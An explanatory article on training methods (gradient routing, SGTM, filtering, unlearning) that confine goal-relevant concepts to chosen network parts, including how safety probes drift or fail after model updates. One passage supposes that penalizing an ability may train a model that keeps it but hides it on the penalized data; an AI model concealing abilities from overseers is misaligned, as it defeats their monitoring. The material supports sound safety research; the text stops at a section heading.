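# Training methods that fix where a neural network stores goal-relevant concepts

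## Why choose a concept's location before training, and how to test whether it stays there

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. For each input, its layers compute intermediate values, called activations, which determine the output. Training repeatedly measures the network's error on some examples (the loss), uses the gradient to find the change in the weights that would reduce the loss fastest, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. In the process, the network learns to represent many concepts, also called features, such as "this text is about biology" or "this answer cheats the test". Ordinary training doesn't specify where the network stores each concept, so anyone who wants to know has to search for it afterwards.

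Some researchers pick a part of the network before training, then train so that a chosen concept forms there. They hope this will let people find, monitor or remove the concept later. Their aim is localization, which means confining a concept or ability to a known part of the network, so that the rest of the network lacks it and works without it. The concepts that matter most for safety are those that shape a system's goals, but most experiments so far have localized subject knowledge or simple behaviors.

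### What happens to a probe when training continues

Engineers usually monitor a concept with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether the concept is present. They fit the probe to one checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. If training continues, the probe may end up measuring something else. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still present, since a linear transformation plus a shift, fitted to activations from before and after those steps, restored the probe in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the drift, so the concept's representation had been stretched and mixed as well as rotated.

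Ordinary product updates can do the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals on two open models of roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters, then froze the probes and updated the models. Duan measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset, lowered it by that much in 43 to 54% of cases. Duan fine-tuned through adapters, small sets of new weights that engineers add to an existing network and can train and remove separately. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least.

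A probe can also fail at a fixed threshold while still ranking prompts about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set an alarm threshold that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger and kept it through public model updates. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons, but in the worst one the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

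Drift on this scale is common but not universal. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's success on benchmark tasks. One probe trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 of pretraining still reached an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Task success is a broad property, though, and the location of a narrower concept may well be less stable.

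### What makes a concept goal-relevant

A concept is goal-relevant if it helps determine what a system pursues or avoids, rather than only what it knows. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a clear example, a network that learned by trial and reward to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers then placed it anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

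Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activations track the position of the cheese. They replaced those activations with ones from another maze. The swap changed the network's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a spot the researchers chose. The position of the cheese is a fact about the maze, and it is goal-relevant here because it steers the agent.

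The same study shows why searching for a concept after training may not be enough. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so the search had missed other parts of the network that steer the agent toward cheese. Deleting the 11 channels would therefore have removed only part of the goal.

### Where a concept can sit in a language model

Language models are mostly transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words). Each token position has a residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, describe the stream as a running sum. With $r_{\ell}(t)$ for its value at position $t$ after layer $\ell$,

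$$r_{\ell}(t) = r_{\ell-1}(t) + F_{\ell}(t) + \sum_{j} A_{\ell,j}(t)$$

Here $F$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward block, which consists of neurons, and each $A$ is the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier positions. Because they all write to one shared stream, several components can supply the same concept, and any later layer can read it. Networks may also store concepts in superposition, with many concepts sharing the same neurons. Deleting a neuron then damages several concepts without cleanly removing any of them.

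The chosen location can be a coordinate or direction of the residual stream, a group of neurons, an adapter, or an expert in a mixture-of-experts layer. Experts are parallel blocks within such a layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Researchers test any of these locations by ablation, which means deleting the part or setting it to zero and seeing what the network loses.

### The case for choosing in advance

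If developers fix a concept's location before training, they do not have to find it afterwards. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest that finding the exact sub-network for a task after training may be too hard. They point to earlier work in which models relearned a concept very quickly after researchers had pruned the parts that seemed to carry it.

The supervisor of that paper made another argument, based on incentives, in a talk also titled *Gradient Routing*. A model trained to help with machine-learning research may also learn to model human psychology, because doing so helps it predict text. If developers penalize that ability on particular data, training may favor a network that keeps the ability but doesn't show it on that data. The supervisor instead proposed letting the model learn the ability and controlling where in the network the learning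 happens.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features through seven checkpoints of two small language models, and most of the changes occur in roughly the first 7% of training. An intervention that starts late therefore acts on a structure that has largely formed.

To choose a concept's location before training, developers have to know which concept will matter and have at least some labeled examples of it. Even then, assigning the concept to one place does not by itself stop the network from building a second copy somewhere else.

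The methods fall into three families:

- Control over which data updates which part. Gradient routing does this with a gradient mask, a rule that blocks or scales the learning signal from chosen data to chosen parts of the network.
- Sparse or modular structure, in which few connections, or separate blocks, keep concepts apart.
- A penalty, added to the loss, for representations that move away from a chosen direction or an earlier checkpoint.

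Dingeto's remedy for drifting probes resembles the penalties. It trains small linear predictors alongside the model and raises the loss whenever they cannot recover the chosen content from the model's activations. In a language model with 160 million parameters, freshly fitted probes then detected 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the added training, and the language-modeling loss rose by only about 0.01. The method keeps the content readable to a new probe, which is a weaker property than keeping it in one place so that an old probe still works.

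### The two usual comparisons: filtering and unlearning

Localization has to compete with simpler ways of removing an ability, such as filtering the subject out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of them to drop. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. The filtered models showed no loss on unrelated abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best treatments applied after training withstood. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading laboratories filter to some degree, and the main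 difficulty is that unwanted passages often appear inside harmless documents, so dropping whole documents also discards useful data.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works much better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for propensities such as toxicity. Goals look more like propensities. If they are right, filtering is a strong baseline for removing virology knowledge but a weak one for removing a tendency to cheat, and a localization method that only matches filtering on virology has not yet been shown to offer anything filtering doesn't.

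The other comparison, unlearning, starts from a finished model and tries to take something out. The standard example is RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, which scrambles the activations on a subject. It uses forget data, the material to remove, and retain data, the material to keep. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the target for the forget data as a fixed random direction $u$ multiplied by a constant $c$. Together with the term that protects the retain data, the loss at a chosen layer is

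$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation in the model under treatment, $h_{\text{frozen}}$ the activation in an untouched copy, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second term counts. The first term pushes activations on the forbidden subject toward noise, and the second holds all others where they were.

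RMU comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The first version of that paper used a method called CUT, which pushed activations from "expert" toward "novice" instead of toward a random vector, as RMU does. CUT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while a general knowledge score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

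Those scores measure what the model answers, and the knowledge may remain. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining the model without the data. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), one edit suppressed a memorized secret in the model's output, but a probe still read it perfectly, and a single step of training on the secret brought it back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports erased concepts that re-emerged even during fine-tuning on unrelated material.

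### Questions to put to every method

A part of a network can be sufficient for an ability without being necessary for it, so a test of location has to check both. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this when they looked for where a coding model represents its next sub-goal, such as "check whether this word is a palindrome". They identified 122 attention heads in a 64-layer model. When they stopped nearly all the other heads in layers 20 and above from attending to the description of the sub-goal, the model still largely succeeded, so the 122 were sufficient. The model also largely succeeded when they cut off the 122 instead, because other heads took over. Performance dropped sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250. A monitor or an off switch on the 122 would therefore have seemed well placed but given very little control over the ability.

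Leakage is the share of what a model learns from unlabeled forget data that ends up outside the removable part. It matters because labels are never complete. A method can appear to work perfectly with full labels but fail when one in ten forget examples is unlabeled.

Confining a concept to one location limits how much the network can share components between tasks. One measure of this drawback is the compute penalty, which is the extra training needed to match an ordinary model's performance, as a percentage of the ordinary model's training. If an ordinary model reaches some loss after 100 billion tokens and the localized model needs 105 billion, the penalty is 5%.

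An arrangement is stable if the concept stays in its part of the network, with the same role, as further training changes the weights. A useful test compares a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes this comparison for public models. If the frozen probe fails but the refitted one succeeds, the concept has probably moved. If both fail, the concept has faded or taken a form the probe cannot detect. Repeating the ablation at the later checkpoint shows whether the part still has the same role.

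### Why deletion and relearning tests leave gaps

If deleting part of a network makes the model lose virology and nothing else, that is good evidence that the rest of the network cannot do virology alone. Monitoring also requires the part's activity to rise when the model uses the concept and stay low otherwise, which deletion doesn't test. A module could be the only place where virology is stored and still be active on every input. Deleting it would remove virology, but an alarm on its activity would be useless. Cloud and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring, with strong activity in a module as the signal, but their main experiments test removal and steering.

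Even when a concept can be read clearly from a model's activations, it may be a poor guide to what the model will do. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of pairs and asked which item belonged to which name. At the last checkpoint of one model, a probe recovered the right answer in 225 of the 272 cases that the model got wrong. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), activations predicted well how settled an agent's choice of action was. But pushing them along a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Other interventions might have worked better, but reading a concept and controlling behavior through it still need separate tests.

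The relearning test trains the model on the removed subject and measures how fast the ability returns. Slow return is evidence that the knowledge was gone, but it doesn't show where the knowledge had been stored. O'Brien and colleagues obtained very slow relearning just by filtering the training data, without assigning biology to any part of the network. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also trained against medical text during pretraining on filtered data. Its 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model that had only been trained on filtered data. This method didn't assign medical knowledge to a chosen location either.

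If an ability returns after the part of the network that held it is deleted, it can form anywhere in what remains. Testing whether a concept stays in place therefore requires a model that keeps that part while it continues to learn. The direct way to do this is to track the concept across checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes one method, which uses a shared dictionary of features for several checkpoints to show which features emerge, persist or disappear.

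## Gradient routing: the first experiments in language models

Gradient routing comes from a 2024 paper by Cloud and colleagues, who trained networks in which chosen data could update only chosen parts. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, language models of up to 0.7 billion parameters and a very small game-playing agent. Two later papers improved on the method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) moved the mask that restricts updates from activations to weights, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used removable modules in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Both build on the 2024 paper's mechanism and its main hypothesis, absorption.

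### How the mask works

In the forward pass of each training step, the network computes its activations and output. In the backward pass, backpropagation applies the chain rule, starting from the error at the output, to compute each weight's gradient. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass.

To write this down, treat the network as a graph. Each node $v$ computes a value and sends it along edges to the nodes $u$ that use it. For each training example $z_i$, the developers give every edge a weight $\alpha$. The routed derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ on that example, written $g_i(v)$, is then

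$$g_i(v) = \sum_{u} \alpha_i(v,u)\; g_i(u)\; \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The formula adds up how much the loss depends on $v$ through each node that uses $v$, after multiplying each contribution by the weight for that edge and that example. The calculation starts at the loss itself, whose derivative is 1, and works backward. If every weight $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 blocks the learning signal along an edge, and a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative weight reverses the signal, so the update moves the parameters behind that edge in the direction that would make the prediction worse.

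The code takes one line. Deep-learning libraries have a stop-gradient operation, written $\text{sg}$ here, that passes a value forward unchanged and lets no gradient back through it. For an activation $a$ and a mask $m$, the layer outputs

$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{sg}(a)$$

The two terms always add up to $a$, so the prediction is the same with or without the mask. The gradient passes only through the first term, which multiplies it by $m$. Cloud and colleagues assigned one mask to each group of data, such as forget data and retain data, and applied it to the outputs of a few layers. The extra arithmetic is negligible compared with the network's matrix multiplications.

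The loss function doesn't change either, so training puts no pressure on the model to hide the ability.

### A worked example of absorption

Suppose two hidden units each contribute 0.2 to an output $y$, so that $y = 0.4$, while the target $t$ is 1. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, the derivative with respect to each contribution is $y - t = -0.6$. At a step size of 0.25, an ordinary update raises each contribution by 0.15, to 0.35. If the example has a forget label and the mask blocks the first unit, only the second rises to 0.35, and the output becomes 0.55.

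The network then trains on a similar example that nobody has labeled, so both units can learn from it. The error is now 0.45, but it would still be 0.6 if the developers had filtered out the labeled example instead of routing it. The first unit therefore gains about 0.11 from the unlabeled example instead of 0.15. The effect grows with more labeled examples, because each masked step removes a quarter of the remaining error. After five such steps the error is about 0.14, and the first unit would gain less than 0.04. When the developers delete the second unit, less of the unlabeled material remains in the first than if they had used filtering.

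Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as an explanation of their results. In their account, routing a limited set of data to a region creates features there that are useful for a broader task. Those features also improve predictions on related, unrouted data, which leaves less error to correct, so the network doesn't learn the same features elsewhere. They add that absorption may also strengthen the features that cause it, since the unrouted data trains those features too.

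The two-unit example assumes its most important step, that the second unit is just as active on the unlabeled example as on the labeled one. In a real network, a unit trained on labeled stories about oak trees might not respond to an unlabeled story about an orchard. The error on that story would stay high, and the rest of the network would learn from it. Even in the two-unit example, the first unit keeps learning if unlabeled examples continue after the single masked step. Both units then grow equally until the error is gone, and the first ends at 0.425, compared with 0.5 after filtering. Shilov and colleagues later directly measured how much absorption reduces leakage in practice.

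### Splitting an autoencoder by digit

The first test used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The images were handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and the code had 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. They also added penalties to the loss, most importantly an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values in the code and so pushes numbers the network doesn't need toward zero.

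To see what each half contained, they trained extra decoders to reconstruct all ten digits from one half alone, without letting this training affect the code. The table gives the average error per pixel for a decoder that received only the half meant for digits 5 to 9.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
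| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, trained only on 5–9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| L1 penalty, no routing, trained only on 5–9 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The decoder reconstructed the digits 5 to 9 well and produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, but only when training combined routing with penalties.

An autoencoder that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 could still encode them as well as the other digits, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities entangled because learning one brings much of the other with it, so filtering the data doesn't remove them. However, filtering combined with a strong L1 penalty came fairly close to the routed result, so a good part of the separation is due to the penalty.

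They describe this split as unnatural for the network, and clean results depended on the exact settings. The same procedure split the internal representation of a 100-class image classifier, but the classifier's accuracy fell significantly.

### "California" in one dimension

Cloud and colleagues next trained a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens of educational web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 on every dimension of the residual stream except the first. In those layers, updates from these positions could therefore reach only the weights that write to that dimension.

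A language model has an output vector for each token, and it scores a token by comparing this vector with the final residual stream. After training, the output vectors most closely aligned with the chosen dimension belonged to variants of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona", "Sacramento" and "Los". The 300 closest tokens also included "Yosemite", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", along with some with no obvious connection, such as "villain" and "timeout". The researchers had not routed any of these words except "California".

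The researchers could also steer the model by changing a single dimension, whereas steering usually means adding a vector with a value for every dimension. When they subtracted 30 from the chosen dimension after layer 10, four of five text samples mentioned California, while none of the five samples without steering did.

Cloud and colleagues take the related words as evidence that routing one token localizes a broader concept. The word list is weaker evidence than it may seem, because related words tend to have similar output vectors in ordinary models too. Once the vector for "California" pointed along the chosen dimension, the vectors for other states would probably have shifted toward it to some extent. The list and the samples also don't show what the model can do when that dimension is set to zero. The experiment is good evidence that developers can choose where to read and steer a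 concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is absent from the rest of the model.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Removal was the subject of the paper's most extensive language experiment. It used an 8-layer transformer with 28 million parameters and 400,000 simple children's stories. Any story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals counted as forget data, which came to 20% of the stories. The researchers call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate:

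- **Expand.** Before training, add 64 neurons to the feed-forward block in each of the first five layers.
- **Route.** Train on all the stories, but on selected words in forget stories, weaken or reverse the learning signal to the original neurons in those layers. The added neurons learn normally.
- **Ablate.** Delete the added neurons, then train briefly on 64 retain stories to repair the damage. The repair usually took no more than two steps.

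The mask was stronger for words that were more specific to forget stories. "Tree" never occurs in retain stories, so it got the strongest mask, with a weight of −0.75 on the original neurons. "Bird" is about four times as frequent in forget stories as in retain stories, and its mask was about 40% of the way from ordinary training to the strongest mask. "Room" got almost no masking. This way the original neurons could still learn common vocabulary from forget stories.

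Cloud and colleagues compared the procedure with data filtering, RMU and a version of DEMix, an older method that gives each kind of text its own expert. They varied the share of forget stories that were labeled, and every method treated the unlabeled ones as retain data. They measured the rise in loss on forget stories immediately after removal and again after retraining on 64 forget stories.

Expand, Route, Ablate removed more knowledge of forests than any other method, including filtering, on both measures whenever some labels were missing. This is the paper's main evidence for absorption. A filtered model still learns about forests from unlabeled stories. In the routed model, the added neurons apparently took up part of that learning, and deleting them removed it. Deletion had almost no effect on a control model that went through the same expansion, deletion and repair without routing,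 so the removal came from the routing.

With complete labels, the advantage disappeared. RMU raised the forget loss most at first, but retraining undid most of its effect. Filtering resisted retraining best. In the talk on gradient routing, the research supervisor described the method as much better than RMU at resisting retraining and slightly worse than a model that had never seen the stories. But in the paper, once Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage to their model, the two methods resisted retraining about equally. Applying RMU after Expand, Route, Ablate worked better than either method alone.

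Because the mask weights on the original neurons are negative, those neurons learn to make a routed word less likely while the added neurons learn to predict it. This suggests another explanation for why the loss rises when the added neurons are deleted: the original neurons might still contain the knowledge but suppress words like "tree". In a preliminary check, Cloud and colleagues compared their model with one trained only on retain stories. Their model had a lower loss on the routed words and a higher loss on the other words in forget stories. Suppression should have produced the reverse, so it is probably not the main explanation. The higher loss on other words could still come partly from general damage.

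Sample texts show that damage. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the model trained only on retain stories continued fluently but treated the tree as a character named Bob who goes shopping for thread. The routed and ablated model produced broken sentences. It also made occasional errors in a story unrelated to trees, about a kind girl.

### Why separate experts failed with partial labels

DEMix is the most informative comparison because it also assigns text to a chosen part of the network. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every feed-forward block of a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. During training, each document's label replaces a learned router, so the expert for that source gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0.

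Deleting an expert worked fairly well when every document had a label. Gururangan and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where higher means worse predictions. In their smallest model, average perplexity across the eight sources was 18.2 with all experts in place. It rose to 28.5 on a source whose expert they had disabled, close to the 30.6 they got from filtering, which meant retraining the model without that source. They warned that disabling an expert doesn't guarantee complete forgetting, because text from every source trains the same attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input).

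Cloud and colleagues built a version with two experts per layer. The forget expert processed labeled forget stories, and the retain expert processed everything else, including unlabeled forget stories. Whenever any forget stories were unlabeled, deleting the forget expert improved the model's predictions on forget stories. The retain expert had trained on far more text, including those unlabeled stories, so it predicted forget stories better than the forget expert did.

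The two-unit example shows what went wrong in DEMix, where only the first unit would be active on an unlabeled example. The output would be 0.2 and the error 0.8, however well the second unit had learned the material. A feature in one expert can't reduce the error that another expert learns from, so absorption can't happen. Gradient routing restricts which parts learn from an example, but all parts still contribute to the prediction. The comparison therefore supports the second step of the hypothesis, which requires the routed features to take part in predictions on unlabeled data.

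This still compares two whole methods. Expand, Route, Ablate also differs from this version of DEMix in that it masks single words, uses negative weights and has a removable part of a different size. An experiment that changed only whether the removable neurons are active on unlabeled stories would test the explanation more directly.

### Removing virology from a larger model

The largest model in the paper had 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, and added about half of the WMDP collection of biology papers so that the training data would cover virology. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "influenza", "vaccine" and "cell", to the first 80 neurons in each of the first eight feed-forward blocks.

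Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.687 on the biology papers and by 1.939 on general web text. At that point the deletion had hurt general text more than the target. The researchers then trained the model on general text for 32 steps, without letting the deleted neurons return, and after that for 20 steps on two of the biology papers. They compared the lowest losses reached with those before deletion:

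| Text | Rise after deletion | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Biology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The second row matters most for absorption. The rise barely changed when the researchers left out the 20 routed words, so the effect extended to virology text more broadly. If the model had only become worse at predicting those words, the rise would have mostly vanished.

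The remaining difference is small in absolute terms. A rise of 0.182 in loss means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 17% lower on average (geometric mean), compared with about 3% lower for general text. These losses were also measured on papers, so they don't measure how many questions about dangerous viruses the model could still answer.

The two recoveries also used different amounts of material. The general text consisted of 4,096 passages, whereas for virology the model saw the same two biology papers over and over. Some of the gap may exist only because the virology material was less varied. The virology experiment also lacks the kind of control that the story experiment had, a model that loses 80 neurons per layer without any routing. The virology experiment gives some evidence that routing a few words can affect a whole subject in a larger model, but Cloud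 and colleagues' description of the result as robust removal seems too strong.

### What the method costs

In the story experiments, performance on retain data fell in proportion to the amount of data that Cloud and colleagues routed. The drop was small with few labels and grew as labeling became more complete. Developers who label their data most thoroughly would therefore lose the most general ability, and with complete labels they could simply filter the data instead.

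The results also depended heavily on settings such as the words to route, the region to send them to and the mask weights. For example, when Cloud and colleagues used attention heads as the removable part, deleting them greatly reduced performance on the retain set. Nearly all the language experiments also chose what to route word by word, regardless of context. That may be adequate for "influenza", but it's much less clear which words to route to localize a concept such as "this answer cheats the test", which depends on the whole exchange.

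Shilov and colleagues tested the original method again when they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At the end of training, its losses were about the same as those of an ordinary filtered model that had completed only 20% of its training. They trace this to the masking of activations, which has two side effects:

- It disrupts learning in earlier layers. The error signal has to pass back through the masked activations to reach those layers, so a mask there changes their updates as well.
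- It lets forget data leak. A neuron has incoming weights, which determine its activation, and outgoing weights, which pass the activation on. Blocking the gradient at the activation protects the incoming weights, but forget data can still change the outgoing ones. Layers without a mask also learn from forget data.

Repairing a model after deletion causes a further problem if the deletion targets a goal. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing that a behavior requires, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the behavior occurs. A security researcher and a criminal hacker have much the same capabilities, so Cloud and colleagues expect the disposition to hack to be easier to localize than the skill. But if developers delete a disposition and then retrain the model to repair the damage, the retraining may change the model's dispositions again. If they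 skip the repair, the rest of the model may respond badly in situations that the deleted part used to control. The paper's one experiment on a goal, with an agent in a 5-by-5 gridworld, worked without repair, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes that environment as a toy setting.

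## Selective gradient masking: removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues call their version of gradient routing selective gradient masking, or SGTM. It masks weights instead of activations, applies the mask in every layer, and switches off the removable part of the network for some of the retain data, so that the rest learns to work without it. They first tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model, then biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

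### What each kind of data updates

In every transformer block, the developers reserve a few neurons and attention heads for the forget data. The weights into and out of these components form the removable part, and nearly all other weights form the retain part.

A single neuron in the retain part shows why it matters where the mask goes. Suppose the neuron has an incoming weight $w$, an outgoing weight $v$ and an activation $a = f(wx)$, and adds $va$ to the layer's output $y$. The chain rule gives three derivatives of the loss $L$:

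$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,a \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,v f'(wx)\,x \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,v f'(wx)\,w$$

The 2024 method has both side effects because masking the activation removes the derivatives for $w$ and $x$ but not the one for $v$. SGTM computes all three derivatives, then sets those for $v$ and $w$ to zero before the optimizer updates the weights. The example therefore changes neither weight, and the removable neurons in earlier layers still get their correct gradient.

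SGTM sorts the training data into three classes:

| Data | Removable part during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget data, labeled as the target subject | On | Removable part only |
| Unlabeled data | On | All |
| Retain data, labeled as something else | Off | Retain part only |

After training, the developers set the weights of the removable part to zero.

The unlabeled class makes absorption possible. If developers treated everything without a forget label as retain data, the removable part would be off whenever the model trained on an unlabeled forget example. The rest of the network would then have to learn the material, as the retain expert did in the DEMix comparison. Developers therefore put most of the data without a forget label in the unlabeled class and use only a random sample as retain data. Any biology in that sample still goes into the weights that developers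 keep.

Deleting part of a network can also make some words extremely improbable, which raises the forget loss even if the model still has much of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this after training by fitting one adjustment for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They did the same for the filtered models and used the corrected losses in their main comparisons.

### Leakage in a bilingual model

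The bilingual model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English, along with their machine translations into Spanish. Spanish was the forget data. In each block, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons. Shilov and colleagues moved some of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled class to imitate a classifier that misses some targets.

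Whenever any Spanish was unlabeled, SGTM removed more of the language than filtering or the 2024 method did. It also preserved English better than the 2024 method, though worse than filtering. When Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of classifier error, SGTM's advantage over filtering was especially large when the classifier caught 40 to 80% of the Spanish. SGTM harmed English most when the classifier was accurate, which is also when filtering works well.

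They then measured how much Spanish reached the retain part. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating Spanish tokens to loss on Spanish. For an SGTM model after deletion, they looked up how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens the SGTM model saw:

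$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{equivalent tokens in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabeled forget tokens}} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

These numbers come from a run in which 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled. After deletion, the model retained as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every forget example that the filter misses. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled.

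These figures may be somewhat too low because Shilov and colleagues left the per-token correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify comparisons between model sizes. If deletion made some Spanish words artificially improbable, the model would seem to have learned less Spanish than it had. Spanish is also easier to identify than biology, since almost every sentence of a Spanish story is recognizably Spanish, while a medical article may contain only two paragraphs of biology.

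Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If the trend continued, SGTM would work best on the largest models, where it matters most. But even the largest model tested is less than a hundredth the size of the ones O'Brien and colleagues used to test filtering. The larger models also trained for longer, with the largest taking about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so their removable parts had more labeled examples from which to specialize. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

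### Gradient-norm evidence for absorption

If absorption occurs, unlabeled Spanish should mainly change the removable part even without a mask. Shilov and colleagues checked this in a bilingual model trained with complete labels by computing its gradients on test stories in both languages with every mask off. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it would change, since the removable part is much smaller than the rest.

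Relative to its size, the removable part received much stronger updates from Spanish stories than from English ones. Spanish stories also changed the removable part more than the retain part, while English stories changed the retain part more. This is direct evidence that the removable part had specialized in Spanish and would keep learning it without labels.

The result for the retain part is weaker. Its updates from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish, so unlabeled Spanish would still change it noticeably. Shilov and colleagues point out that this seems to conflict with the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, so a large update may not teach the model much Spanish. The gradients therefore support one half of the absorption hypothesis, that the specialized part attracts further learning. The leakage measurement is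 better evidence for the other half, that the retain part learns less as a result.

Models trained on Wikipedia also show an indirect sign of absorption. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models of 254 million parameters. Each began with ordinary training and switched to SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its steps. The more SGTM a model received, the further its representations of biology articles moved from those of other articles. Its representations of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from the rest, though three to four times less. SGTM had treated these articles the same as the rest, so Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused the shift, because these neighboring subjects contain unlabeled biology.

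The separation also made later unlearning with RMU less damaging. For the same rise in biology loss, RMU raised the loss on other subjects about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one.

Their models also give some idea of how late SGTM can start. The largest jump in separation came between 40 and 60% of steps, so a model that had completed 40% of its training could still learn to represent biology separately. Starting 20 percentage points later had much less effect, perhaps partly because the learning rate falls toward the end of training. Wybitul and colleagues didn't delete the biology part, so it is unclear how much knowledge deletion would have removed after a late start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider SGTM unsuitable for models that have finished pretraining, because the knowledge has by then spread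 through the weights.

### Biology on Wikipedia

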